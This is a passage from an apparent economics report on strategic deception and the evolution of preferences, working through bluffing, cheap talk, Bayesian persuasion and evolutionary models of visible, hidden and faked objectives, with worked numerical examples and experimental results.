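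Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks. The second player always bets with a king. If it never bet with a jack, the first player would fold to every bet, so the second player could win the pot by betting with a jack. If it always bet with a jack, the first player would always call. In equilibrium, the second player bets with the jack exactly a third of the time, so three bets in four come from a king. If the first player calls, it loses two chips three times in four and wins two chips otherwise, for an average loss of one chip, the same as from folding. The first player can also bluff by opening with a bet when it holds a jack. It can do this up to a third of the time, as long as it bets with a king three times as often.

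On average, a player with a jack does no better by betting than by checking. Bluffing with the jack helps indirectly, because an opponent that has to allow for bluffs will call some of the bets the player makes with a king. According to Sobel, this is typical of two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If a player with private information randomises in equilibrium, it is bluffing except in unusual cases.

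Agents may still lie to a counterparty that can check the facts if checking is costly. Sobel describes such a game, taken from work by Kristóf Madarász. In a version with illustrative numbers, a supplier's stock is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and only A knows which. A earns 1 for reporting that it is sound, but incurs a penalty of 4 if B audits the report and finds it false. B estimates the probability that the stock is sound, and loses the squared difference between this estimate and the truth (1 if sound, 0 if faulty). An audit costs B between 0 and 0.75, with every value equally likely, and only B knows the cost.

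In equilibrium, A tells the truth about sound stock and lies about faulty stock a third of the time. A report of "sound" is therefore true three times in four, which makes an audit worth 3/16 to B. B's audit cost is below this a quarter of the time, so A's expected penalty for each lie is 1, which equals the reward. If the penalty were 8, A would lie about faulty stock only about 12% of the time. No penalty could eliminate lying in this game, because B would stop auditing if A never lied.

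### Promises to cooperate

A may also mislead B about what it will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever B does, A gains one unit by defecting. If B knows this, it will ignore A's promise to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin explain why with two tests. A promise is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A's promise to cooperate fails both tests.

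In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann described a game in which a promise passes the first test and fails the second. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting rabbits. A hunter does slightly better at catching rabbits if the other is not competing for them. Farrell and Rabin give these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
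| **A hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two equilibria in which the hunters do not randomise: both hunt the stag, or both hunt rabbits. Hunting the stag is efficient but risky, since it is worthwhile only if the other hunter is at least 7/8 likely to do the same. Suppose A says it will hunt the stag. Whatever A plans to do, it wants B to hunt the stag, because A then gets 9 instead of 0 if it hunts the stag too, and 8 instead of 7 if it hunts rabbits. A would therefore make the same promise either way. Aumann concluded that even if the hunters agree to hunt the stag, neither learns anything about what the other will do. The hunters already know each other's objectives, so disclosing them would add no information.

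Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talking would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. If A expects B to believe the promise, A does best to keep it, because keeping it yields 9 and breaking it yields 8, so B would be right to trust A. Farrell had suggested earlier that Aumann's argument is compelling if A chooses its action before its message, but that the outcome is less clear if A speaks first.

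Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both claims with 252 participants in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing partners, and in the rounds with messages, one of each pair sent the other a written note saying which action it intended to take or had taken. The table counts hunting the stag as cooperation:

| Game and order of decisions | Sender signals cooperation | Both cooperate |
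|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message then action | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action then message | 82% | 38% |
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then action | 79% | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, only about one in ten senders who promised to cooperate did so, and receivers trusted them about as rarely. The subjects were therefore willing to write something false, so a general taste for honesty cannot explain the 86%. When senders had already acted, two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time and two almost never, and the strictest statistical test found no significant difference between these sessions and those without messages. Schlag and Vida (2015) also distinguish talk about future plans from talk about past actions, in a theory in which players believe messages whenever they can.

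Other evidence is more favourable to Aumann. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players send messages at once. Charness reports that players signalled the efficient action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, while players who could not communicate took it 19% of the time. Clark and colleagues also tested a version in which a player taking the safe action earned the same whatever the other did, and so had nothing to gain from a false promise. When both players promised the efficient action, they took it 96% of the time in this version but only 50% of the time in Aumann's game. When Charness repeated Aumann's game with Clark, Kay and Sefton's payoffs but only one sender, both players cooperated 84% of the time. A known incentive to mislead can therefore make promises much less reliable, but the size of the effect seems to depend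 on who sends messages and when.

### Lying, deceiving and causing loss

B knows A's bias and discounts what A says, and the poker player knows how often its opponent bluffs. Their estimates are correct on average, so in a sense neither is fooled, and it may seem wrong to call any of this deception when the agents are rational.

But A decides what to say after seeing the facts, so its incentive depends on the particular case, where B can be badly wrong. A player that holds a queen and folds to a bet from an opponent holding a jack acts as it would have against a king, and it would have called if it had seen the jack. It therefore has a false belief by the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues, and because of that belief its opponent wins one chip instead of losing two.

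Besides lying and deception, Sobel defines damage, which a message causes if the receiver would have chosen better after a different one. The three can come apart even when both sides reason perfectly:

- *Damage without lying or deception.* In the ordering example, suppose that t is 0.14. A says "middle", which is true, and B orders 0.30. If A had said "low", B would have ordered 0.07, which is closer to what it needs. The message is not deceptive by Sobel's definition, because B would have given no weight to the true value after any other message. B suffers this kind of loss whenever t is up to 0.05 above one of the two cut-offs, which happens one time in ten.
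- *Lying without deception.* If A and B both came to use "low" for the middle range and "middle" for the low one, A would say something literally false each time it used either word. B would learn exactly as much as before.
- *Deception without lying.* A bet with a jack has no literal meaning, so it cannot be a lie, but it moves the opponent's beliefs away from the truth.

In the ordering example, B would lose more by ignoring A, about 0.083 on average instead of 0.016. Sobel points out that B knows A will sometimes lead it to a worse choice, but listens anyway because A's messages help it more than they hurt.

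All this also assumes that B reasons correctly, which it may not do even if it knows A's objective. Sobel describes a model by Vincent Crawford in which one player announces what it will do before a game of pure conflict. If both players are fully rational, the receiver ignores the announcement and nobody is deceived. If some senders are always truthful and some receivers take every announcement literally, a sophisticated sender can profit by lying to the literal-minded receivers, even if they know that the sender wants to beat them.

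### What a known objective tells the receiver

If B knows A's objective, it knows how much to discount what A says. Suppose a supplier is good or bad with equal probability, and only A knows which. B's contribution to a joint order equals the probability it assigns to the supplier being good. A is equally likely to be unbiased, wanting B's contribution to match the truth, or biased, wanting it to be as large as possible. If B cannot tell which kind A is, an unbiased A tells the truth and a biased A always says "good". B then contributes 2/3 when it hears "good" and nothing when it hears "bad".

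If B could see A's objective, it would believe an unbiased A completely, and it would ignore a biased A and contribute 1/2. Disclosure would therefore remove the extra 1/6 that a biased A gained by passing for an unbiased one, and B's average squared error would fall from 1/6 to 1/8. But B still could not get a biased A to reveal which kind of supplier B is dealing with. Sobel cites a richer model of this kind by Morgan and Stocken, and notes that it offers more opportunities to deceive than a model in which every sender is biased.

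Knowing A's bias helps B more if A is penalized for exaggerating. In the ordering example, suppose that t has no upper or lower limit and that A also loses the square of the gap between its report and the truth. In equilibrium, A overstates t by b. If B knows that b is 0.05, it subtracts 0.05 and learns the true quantity. If B knew only that b was either 0 or 0.05, it could not tell how much to subtract. Sobel describes a more general model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, in which lying is also penalized and the receiver can also end up fully informed. A accepts the penalty even though its exaggeration doesn't mislead B, because B would subtract 0.05 from an honest report too and order too little.

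A can also gain, without hiding its objective or its method, if it can commit in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. In Bayesian persuasion, a model introduced by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, the sender publicly commits to such a rule before learning the facts. Suppose that a professor wants an employer to hire every student, but only a third of the students are strong. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student, loses 1 from hiring a weak one, and hires whenever it expects at least to break even. Without a commitment, the professor would praise every student and the employer would hire nobody. If the professor always told the truth, the employer would hire only the strong third.

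The professor does best by committing to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then equally likely to be strong or weak, which is just enough for the employer to hire them. Two thirds of the students get jobs, and the employer gains nothing on average. The employer knows what the professor wants and exactly how the professor writes letters, but it still hires students it would have rejected if it had known they were weak.

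In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play the professor and the employer, using written letters instead of a yes-or-no signal. They searched for the prompts that gave each model its best strategy, and report that their method reproduced the classic theoretical results. Because they built the commitment into the game, their experiments do not show that a model would keep its commitment if it could gain by breaking it.

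The receiver can also benefit from committing to limit what it sees. Whitmeyer (2020), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, gives the example of a head office that wants to close a branch only if it is not viable. The branch is viable with probability 2/3, and only its manager knows whether it is. The head office gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The manager prefers to invest in a viable branch and not in a failing one, but cares even more about keeping the branch open. If the head office sees whether the manager has invested, the manager of a failing branch also invests, to make it look viable. The head office then learns nothing, keeps the branch open in either case, and is right with probability 2/3.

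Suppose instead that the head office hears only from a neutral intermediary, who always reports "fine" if the manager invested and reports "bad" half the time if not. The manager of a failing branch gets 2 from investing and staying open. Not investing gives the manager 3 if the branch stays open and 1 if it closes, which also averages 2, so the manager is willing to make the honest choice and not invest. The head office is now right 5/6 of the time. The arrangement works only if the head office cannot see the investment decision. If it could, it would close every branch that had not invested, and managers of failing branches would go back to investing.

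## Which objectives survive when they are visible, hidden or seen some of the time

The fourth premise in the case for disclosure is that agents play better when they can see one another's objectives. This may be false in a single game, such as a prisoner's dilemma between agents that care only about their own payoffs. But the mix of objectives in a population can change as people copy successful agents and drop others, and visibility affects which agents succeed. Economists have studied this process since the early 1990s, mostly to explain why people are altruistic, spiteful or fair-minded.

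### Objectives that work as commitments

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the standard method, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. In this approach, an agent's objective determines its behaviour, which determines its material payoff. This payoff, called fitness, determines how fast the objective spreads. In *What to Maximize if You Must* (2003), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel note that the same mathematics applies without offspring if agents imitate successful decision rules, or if successful agents take part in a larger share of all transactions.

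For example, suppose A offers B part of the discount of 100, in whole units. If B refuses, neither gets anything. A B that cares only about its payoff would accept 1, so A offers 1. Now suppose that B would rather refuse than accept less than 40. If A can see this, it offers 40, and B earns 39 more without ever having to refuse anything. B's objective therefore spreads. If A can't see it and few agents share it, A still offers 1, B refuses, and the objective dies out. (If more than about 39% of agents shared it, A would offer everyone 40, and both kinds of agent would earn the same.)

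A visible objective can thus work as a commitment, whereas a mere threat to refuse would be cheap talk. Heifetz and colleagues trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work and cite Robert Frank's argument that emotions can be useful commitments. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) summarises Frank's 1987 model as showing that success depends on both being able to commit and being able to identify others who are committed.

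Heifetz and colleagues show how general this advantage is. Suppose two suppliers, A and B, choose quantities x and y. The price is 12 − x − y and production costs nothing, so A's profit is x(12 − x − y). If both maximise profit, each sells 4 and earns 16. Now suppose A's objective adds a bonus of 0.3 per unit sold, and B can see this. A sells 4.2, B cuts back to 3.9, and A earns 16.38. If B had stayed at 4, A would have earned 15.96. A loses 0.04 through its distorted choice but gains 0.42 through B's response.

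A loses little because it starts at the quantity that maximises its profit, where a slight change barely reduces that profit, but B's response need not be small. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game with smooth payoffs and continuous choices, some amount of almost any kind of distortion benefits the agent. The distortion must go in the right direction, so slight spite hurts the agent in a game where slight altruism would help it.

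A bonus that helps one agent can leave both worse off when both adopt one. If only A's objective can vary, A does best with a bonus of 3, which earns it 18 and leaves B with 9. If both objectives can vary, each supplier settles on a bonus of 2.4, sells 4.8 units and earns 11.52. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives conditions under which a population moves to a single level of distortion from any starting mix that includes every level, and this example meets them. If objectives were hidden, profit maximisers would do best and earn 16 each. If both suppliers limited their sales to 3 units each, they would each earn 18.

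In the example, objectives can differ only in the size of a bonus. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that such limits can exclude the newcomers that would destabilize an inefficient population. The result changes when agents can have any objective.

### A model with every possible objective

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya removed these limits in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They also let the degree of observability, p, take any value from 0 to 1. Their model works as follows:

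1. Agents from one large population meet in random pairs and play a game with a finite number of actions. The game is the same from both sides, and its payoffs are fitness.
2. An agent's type is a utility function over the outcomes of the game. It can be any such function, so an agent may value its own fitness, the other's, both or neither.
3. Each agent sees the other's type with probability p. Otherwise it sees nothing and knows only how common each type is. The two observations are independent, so both agents see with probability p², exactly one sees with probability 2p(1 − p), and neither sees with probability (1 − p)². An agent does not know whether the other has seen its type.
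4. The agents play an equilibrium. Each type chooses whatever maximises its own utility, given what it has seen and how the others behave.
5. All types already present earn the same average fitness, because otherwise some would be dying out.
6. A few newcomers with a different objective enter, and the enlarged population again plays an equilibrium.

The original outcome is stable if, whenever the newcomers are rare enough, the enlarged population has an equilibrium in which play stays close to what it was, and the incumbents earn at least as much as the newcomers in every such equilibrium. An outcome is efficient in this model if no other strategy would give a higher payoff when both agents used it. This is a weaker standard than the highest total payoff, because in some games the agents could earn more in total by taking different roles.

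When objectives are always visible (p = 1), every stable outcome is efficient, and every efficient strict equilibrium is stable. (A Nash equilibrium is strict if any agent that changed its action alone would do worse.) When objectives are always hidden (p = 0), every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game in fitness, and every strict equilibrium is stable, whether or not it is efficient.

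### The secret handshake

The explanation for why visible objectives favour efficiency goes back to Arthur Robson's 1990 idea of a secret handshake, which *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) describes clearly. A few newcomers enter a population that plays an inefficient outcome. They recognise one another by a signal that the incumbents don't notice. Two newcomers who meet play a better outcome, but a newcomer who meets an incumbent gets no signal back and behaves like an incumbent. Newcomers do as well against incumbents as incumbents do, and better against each other, so they spread.

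In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, suppose everyone defects and earns 1. Newcomers then arrive and make up 1% of the population. They defect against incumbents and cooperate with one another, so they earn 1 in 99% of their meetings and 3 in the rest. They average 1.02 and the incumbents average 1, so mutual defection is unstable.

In the model of Dekel and colleagues, the handshake is not really secret, because the incumbents can see that a newcomer is different. But they care only about outcomes, and the newcomer behaves towards them just as another incumbent would, so they have no reason to change their own behaviour.

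Mutual cooperation is efficient but not a Nash equilibrium in fitness, so the result about strict equilibria doesn't guarantee that it is stable. Its stability depends on the incumbents' objective. For example, the hospital's agent that counted a loss of 2 whenever it defected on a cooperator prefers to cooperate as long as the other agent cooperates at least half the time. A newcomer that is indifferent between all outcomes may cooperate with it 60% of the time. The incumbent knows this and still cooperates, so the newcomer earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, which is more than the 3 that incumbents earn with each other.

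If the incumbents counted a loss of only 1, they would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a sure cooperator, and would defect against anyone less likely to cooperate. The 60% cooperator would then earn 0.4 from them, and no newcomer could earn more than 3. Cooperation among these agents is stable when p = 1. A weaker dislike of exploiting others is safer here because it gives a counterparty less opportunity to exploit it.

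### Hidden objectives

When objectives are hidden (p = 0), newcomers can't recognise one another, so the handshake fails. In a population of defectors, newcomers that cooperate meet almost only defectors and earn 0 each time, instead of the 1 they would get by defecting, so mutual defection is stable. Mutual cooperation is unstable whatever objective sustains it, because a newcomer that always defects earns 4 from each cooperator, and the cooperators can't tell it apart from themselves.

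A surviving agent may care about something other than its own fitness. One that likes defecting for its own sake would behave the same way in this game and survive equally well. Herold and Kuzmics cite Ely and Yilankaya's finding that hidden objectives lead to play *as if* agents were maximising fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population therefore ends up with the worst total payoff when objectives are hidden, an outcome that visible objectives rule out. This is the strongest support for the fourth premise in this literature.

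### When agents see objectives only some of the time

Dekel and colleagues then ask whether these results survive when p is close to an extreme. The answer for outcomes in which everyone takes the same action with certainty is:

| Chance of seeing the objective | What a stable outcome must be | Which outcomes are sure to be stable |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Efficient | Efficient strict equilibria |
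| p close to 1 | Efficient | Efficient strict equilibria |
| p close to 0 | Nash equilibrium | Efficient strict equilibria |
| p = 0 | Nash equilibrium | All strict equilibria |

The requirements carry over, but an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when p = 0 may become unstable as soon as p is positive, however small it is. Dekel and colleagues show this with a coordination game. The same thing happens in the following game with illustrative numbers, which raises the reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 5:

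| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both strict equilibria. Suppose that everyone defects. Newcomers arrive that cooperate when they see that they are facing another newcomer, and defect otherwise. They need an objective that makes them willing to cooperate if there is even a small chance, p, that the other will too. When two of them meet, there are three cases:

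- Both see, with probability p². Each gets 5.
- Only one sees, with probability 2p(1 − p). It cooperates and gets 0 while the other gets 4, so they average 2.
- Neither sees, with probability (1 − p)². Each gets 1.

The newcomers' average payoff against each other is 5p² + 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², or 1 + 2p + 2p², which is above 1 for any positive p. Against incumbents they earn 1, just as the incumbents do, so the newcomers spread.

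When p is small, the middle case, in which only one newcomer recognises the other, matters most. The newcomer that cooperates without being recognised loses 1, but the other gains 3. Each is equally likely to be the one that sees, so both gain on average. The newcomers would fail if a lone cooperator lost more than it gave, as in the stag hunt from the previous section, where a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0 instead of 7, while the other gets 8 instead of 7. The next table compares newcomers' average payoffs against each other in the two games.

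| Chance p of seeing the objective | Coordination game (incumbents earn 1) | Stag hunt (incumbents earn 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 6.94 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 6.48 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.42 | 8.08 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 9.00 |

In the stag hunt, newcomers gain only if p is above 3/4. Below that, a population that hunts rabbits is stable even though everyone would prefer to hunt the stag. A modest improvement in observability may therefore have no effect in one game but change the outcome in another.

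In the original prisoner's dilemma, the same newcomers earn 1 + 2p against each other, so mutual defection is unstable for every positive p. When p is close to 0, mutual cooperation is also unstable because it isn't a Nash equilibrium, so no outcome in which everyone takes the same action is stable. Heifetz and colleagues note that, in general, a stable outcome may not exist when objectives are partly observable, because visible objectives require an efficient outcome and hidden ones require a Nash equilibrium. The model doesn't predict what such a population would do instead.

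### A rare clear view and a frequent blurred one

In this model, an agent often sees nothing of the other agent's objective, but what it does see is always correct. *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (Pardo, 2015) attributes the fragility of strict equilibria to this assumption. The published version, *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017), proves that all strict equilibria are stable if the signal about the other agent's objective is almost uninformative, however often it arrives.

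The prisoner's dilemma shows why a mistaken signal matters so much. Suppose that incumbents always defect, that 1% of agents are newcomers, and that a newcomer cooperates whenever its signal indicates another newcomer. Compare two kinds of signal:

| | Newcomers earn | Incumbents earn |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct, but arrives one time in a hundred | 1.0002 | 1.000 |
| Arrives every time, but is correct only 60% of the time | 0.616 | 1.012 |

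With the rare clear signal, newcomers never cooperate with an incumbent by mistake, so they have a tiny advantage. With the frequent blurred signal, they mistake 40% of incumbents for newcomers and lose 1 each time. The blurred signal is still better for most purposes. If the two types were equally common, an agent could use it to guess another's type correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the clear signal.

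The handshake, however, depends on how often a newcomer is right when it identifies another agent as a newcomer. A newcomer loses 1 each time it cooperates and gains 3 each time another newcomer recognises it. Other newcomers recognise it as often as it recognises them, so cooperating benefits rare newcomers only if more than a third of their identifications are correct. With the 60% signal, about 1.5% are correct.

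Even a good test can fall below this threshold if newcomers are rare enough. If one agent in a thousand was a newcomer, a test that recognised every newcomer and misidentified 1% of incumbents would be right in about 9% of the cases where it identified an agent as a newcomer. "Partial observability" can mean that inspection usually finds nothing but is never wrong, or that it always returns an answer but is often wrong. The first kind can upset an inefficient equilibrium, while the second may leave it in place.

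Blurring does less damage where agents can adjust their behaviour by small amounts. In an example with continuous choices, Heifetz and colleagues let agents see objectives in only some interactions, see them with noise, or signal them at a cost. In all three, distorted objectives survive for almost all values of the model's parameters. In the case of the two suppliers, if B sees A's objective one time in ten, a bonus of about 0.2 per unit still earns A about 0.01 more than maximising profit. A supplier that can vary its quantity continuously responds to even a small change in how sure it is of what it faces, whereas a strict equilibrium between a few fixed actions has a margin within which such a change doesn't alter an agent's action.

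### Buyers, sellers and other separate populations

Dekel and colleagues draw both agents from the same population, but a buyer doesn't usually compete with sellers for survival. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend the model to agents from separate populations, each with its own actions and payoffs. Newcomers may appear in several populations at once, and the incumbents withstand them if the newcomers do worse than the incumbents in at least one of those populations.

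If everyone can see everyone's objective, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, but this doesn't determine how the gains are divided. With two populations, any Pareto-efficient strict equilibrium is stable for every value of p. Tu and Juang also give a prisoner's dilemma in which the only equilibrium, though strict, is unstable for every positive p, so the instability isn't limited to a single population.

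Two results are weaker than before. If p is slightly below 1, an outcome may survive even though a change would help one side without hurting the other. Among outcomes in which agents take fixed actions, Tu and Juang can rule out only those where every side could do better at once. And with three or more populations, newcomers can upset even a Pareto-efficient strict equilibrium, because they can make up in some meetings what they lose in others. Tu and Juang avoid this by requiring that whenever any group departs from the equilibrium, its total payoff falls. A market with buyers, sellers and brokers could fail to meet this condition even if no single agent had a reason to change its behaviour.

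### Objectives that depend on whom an agent meets

The agents in these models can have any objective about outcomes, but they can't care whom they are dealing with, although people seem to. Herold and Kuzmics cite an experiment by Charness and Levine in which the wage depended partly on the firm's choice and partly on luck. Workers responded differently to the same wage depending on whether it came from a generous firm that had been unlucky or a mean firm that had been lucky.

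Herold and Kuzmics make only one change to the model of Dekel and colleagues, which is to let an agent's objective depend on the other agent's type. The link between visibility and efficiency then disappears. If p is close enough to 1, any outcome in which both agents use the same strategy is stable, provided it gives them more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent. They prove this for a stronger kind of stability, in which the incumbents earn strictly more than any newcomer.

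An agent in the prisoner's dilemma can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting. Herold and Kuzmics construct an objective under which incumbents cooperate with their own kind only 10% of the time, earning 1.2 on average, and seek only to minimise the payoff of any other type. When two incumbents meet, each prefers to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. The strengths of these preferences are chosen so that cooperating 10% of the time is the only symmetric equilibrium.

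Newcomers who try the handshake make up 1% of the population. They cooperate with one another and defect against incumbents, who recognize them and always defect in return. The newcomers earn 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, while the incumbents earn about 1.2, so the population stays as it is, although everyone could be earning 3. Any other rate of cooperation above zero is stable in the same way, so visible objectives are compatible with almost any average payoff from 1 to 3.

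Allowing more objectives doesn't displace the spiteful type, which withstands all of them. It doesn't always need to see the other agent's objective perfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma, incumbents only need to know that the other agent is an outsider, not which kind. In some other games, the spiteful type survives even when p, the probability of seeing the other agent's objective, is far below 1. But when p is close to 0, the earlier result still holds and a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium. As p rises, the range of stable outcomes may widen gradually or jump, depending on the game.

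Herold and Kuzmics argue that even a population whose agents all treat everyone alike, with no such spiteful objective, is vulnerable to drift in many games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose everyone cooperates and earns 3. A variant appears that treats all existing types the same way but would cooperate with a type Z, which doesn't exist yet, even if Z defected. The variant earns the same as everyone else, so it can become common by chance. If Z then appears and defects, it earns close to 4.

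The case for disclosure therefore assumes that agents' objectives depend only on what other agents do. Under that assumption, seeing one another's objectives leads agents away from inefficient outcomes. If their objectives also depend on which objectives others have, agents can use the same information to exclude or punish any agent with a different objective, including those that would have made everyone better off.

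### Where the information comes from

In 2001, the economist Larry Samuelson objected that work on the indirect evolutionary approach had considered only a few possible objectives and had relied on agents being able to see them. Dekel and colleagues answer the first objection by allowing every objective over outcomes. They answer the second only in part, because they vary p, the probability that an agent's objective is seen, but don't explain what determines it. Agents would try to influence p themselves, raising it if they gain from being seen and lowering it if they gain from being misread.

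Herold and Kuzmics doubt that agents would reveal their types truthfully if asked, especially if the answer affected how their counterparties behaved. They therefore interpret observability as a visible difference that agents cannot hide, as though each could see the other's genetic code. This interpretation makes the model consistent, but it assumes that agents reveal their objectives and that nobody can fake them, which are the second and third premises in the case for disclosure.

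Wang and Wu go further towards explaining where the information comes from by letting agents choose their partners. Agents in their model can't see one another's types, only public labels, but they know how common each type is behind each label. Two agents can leave their partners for each other if both would gain and they could agree on behaviour that neither would want to depart from. Which types are behind a label therefore depends partly on who has been willing to pair with whom.

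Wang and Wu study two kinds of objective that succeed when types are visible. One puts efficient play first and the agent's own payoff second. The other, called parochial, gives an agent utility only from dealing with its own type, and in those dealings it wants the highest joint payoff. If types are hidden, the first can lose its advantage, because an agent that seeks a new partner risks having a different type accept the offer and then behave badly. This risk doesn't stop a parochial agent from leaving a bad match, because it gets nothing from dealing with other types. In every stable outcome, agents then pair up by label, and agents who share a label that may include parochial agents play efficiently. Efficient play can therefore survive without anyone seeing an objective directly, although the result assumes that agents can change partners freely and that some of them care only about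 their own type.

Samuelson's objection also concerns mimics. In Robson's original story, the handshake is only a signal, and an agent with any objective could learn to give it. Suppose the newcomers have taken over a population of defectors and cooperate with anyone who knows the handshake, earning 3 each. A mimic that gives the handshake and then defects earns 4 from each of them, so mimics spread and the population returns to defection. Dekel and colleagues exclude this by assuming that what an agent sees is the objective itself, which no agent can fake. If agents can instead give up some of their payoff to gain the ability to fake an objective, the result depends on how much they give up and how often the faking works.

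## Which objectives survive when agents can fake them

The models in the previous section take as given how well agents see one another's objectives. Robson and Samuelson objected in 2011 that this leaves the theory incomplete, because people and animals often mislead others about their intentions, and their ability to do so has evolved. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) therefore lets the ability to deceive evolve along with objectives. In its model, an agent can give up some payoff to be able to fake its objective. The model tests the third premise in the case for disclosure, that what the counterparty sees is accurate and nobody can fake it.

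### Paying for the ability to deceive

The model works as follows:

1. Agents meet in random pairs and play a game for fitness, as in the model of Dekel and colleagues.
2. An agent's type has two parts. One is its objective, which can be any utility function over outcomes. The other is its cognitive level, n, which is 1 or a higher whole number.
3. Level n costs an agent k_n in fitness. Level 1 is free, and the cost rises without limit as n rises.
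4. When an agent of level n meets one of a lower level n′, it deceives the other with probability q(n, n′). No agent can deceive another of the same level or higher.
5. If nobody is deceived, both agents see each other's objectives and play a Nash equilibrium given those objectives.

A deceiver sees its victim's objective and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim chooses its best response to that belief, so the deceiver can bring about any action that the victim would choose under some belief, but no other. A *deception equilibrium* is the pair of actions the deceiver likes best within this limit. If several responses are equally good for the victim, the deceiver picks among them.

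In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, the ability to deceive is valuable only against agents that are willing to cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. The hospital's agent, which counted a loss of 2 for defecting on a cooperator, cooperates if it expects cooperation. A deceiver can make it expect cooperation, then defect and get 4. An agent that cares only about its own payoff defects whatever it believes, so the deceiver gains nothing.

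An outcome is stable, roughly as before, if a small group of newcomers cannot earn more than the incumbents, whose behaviour towards one another stays the same. Heller and Mohlin also allow the newcomers to arrive with several different objectives and levels at once. Two numbers then determine whether an outcome in which everyone takes the same action, a, can be stable. Writing π(a′, a) for the payoff from playing a′ against a, they are:

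- the deviation gain, g = the highest value of π(a′, a) − π(a, a) over all actions a′
- the effective cost of deception, c = the lowest value of k_n / q(n, 1) over all levels n of 2 or more

The deviation gain is the most that an agent can add to its payoff by changing its strategy while all the others keep theirs. It is 1 for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 for any Nash equilibrium. The effective cost is the lowest average cost per successful deception of a level-1 agent that a deceiver can achieve by choosing its own level.

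### Why stable outcomes are efficient

Heller and Mohlin's main result covers games they call generic, in which no two combinations of actions give an agent the same payoff or produce the same total payoff. In such a game, every stable population plays the efficient outcome in every meeting, even if deception requires almost no resources and always succeeds.

Suppose agents of the highest level play inefficiently when they meet each other. Newcomers of the same level can use the secret handshake, playing efficiently among themselves and behaving as the incumbents do towards everyone else. Their level reduces their payoff by the same amount, nobody can deceive them, and they earn more when they meet each other, so they spread. For agents at lower levels, Heller and Mohlin construct a newcomer whose objective differs from the incumbent's just enough to make it willing to play efficiently with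 its own kind.

For a mixture of types to last, agents must also play efficiently with other types. Suppose that two types in the prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with their own kind, earning 3, and defect against the other, earning 1. If they are equally common, each earns 2 on average. If one grows to 60% of the population, it earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and the other earns 1.8, so the larger group keeps growing and the mixture cannot last.

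A lower-level agent could still earn more than the efficient payoff from a higher-level one, but only if the higher-level agent is willing to take an action that others can exploit. If that agent is below the highest level, agents at the highest level would exploit it too, so they could not be playing efficiently with it. If it is at the highest level, newcomers at that level could copy whoever is exploiting it and earn more than it does.

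Once everyone takes the same action, the ability to deceive has no benefit but still uses resources, so agents without it do better. Everyone in a stable population of this kind is therefore at level 1 and nobody deceives anyone, so deception matters only because a newcomer might try it.

"Efficient" here means the highest total payoff, which is stricter than the standard Dekel and colleagues used. The difference comes from allowing several kinds of newcomer at once. Suppose a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma earned 8 instead of 4. The pair's total would then be 8, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Three kinds of newcomer could exploit one another in a circle, with the first defecting on the second, the second on the third and the third on the first. Each would average 4 in its meetings with the other two kinds, so mutual cooperation would be unstable, and so would every other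 outcome.

A stable outcome becomes possible again if chance assigns the two agents different roles before they play. Both agents can then follow the rule "defect in the first role and cooperate in the second", which earns 4 on average. An agent could gain 1 by defecting in the second role too, and it is in that role half the time, so the deviation gain is 0.5.

### When the efficient outcome survives deception

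Efficiency is necessary for stability but not sufficient. A *punishment action* holds the other agent below the efficient payoff whatever that other agent does. Heller and Mohlin show that if a game has such an action, an efficient action is stable exactly when g is at most c. Many economic games have a punishment action. A firm can set its price to zero or flood the market, a member of a group can contribute nothing to a common project, and a bargainer can insist on the whole surplus. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment action is to defect, since no agent can earn more than 1 against a defector.

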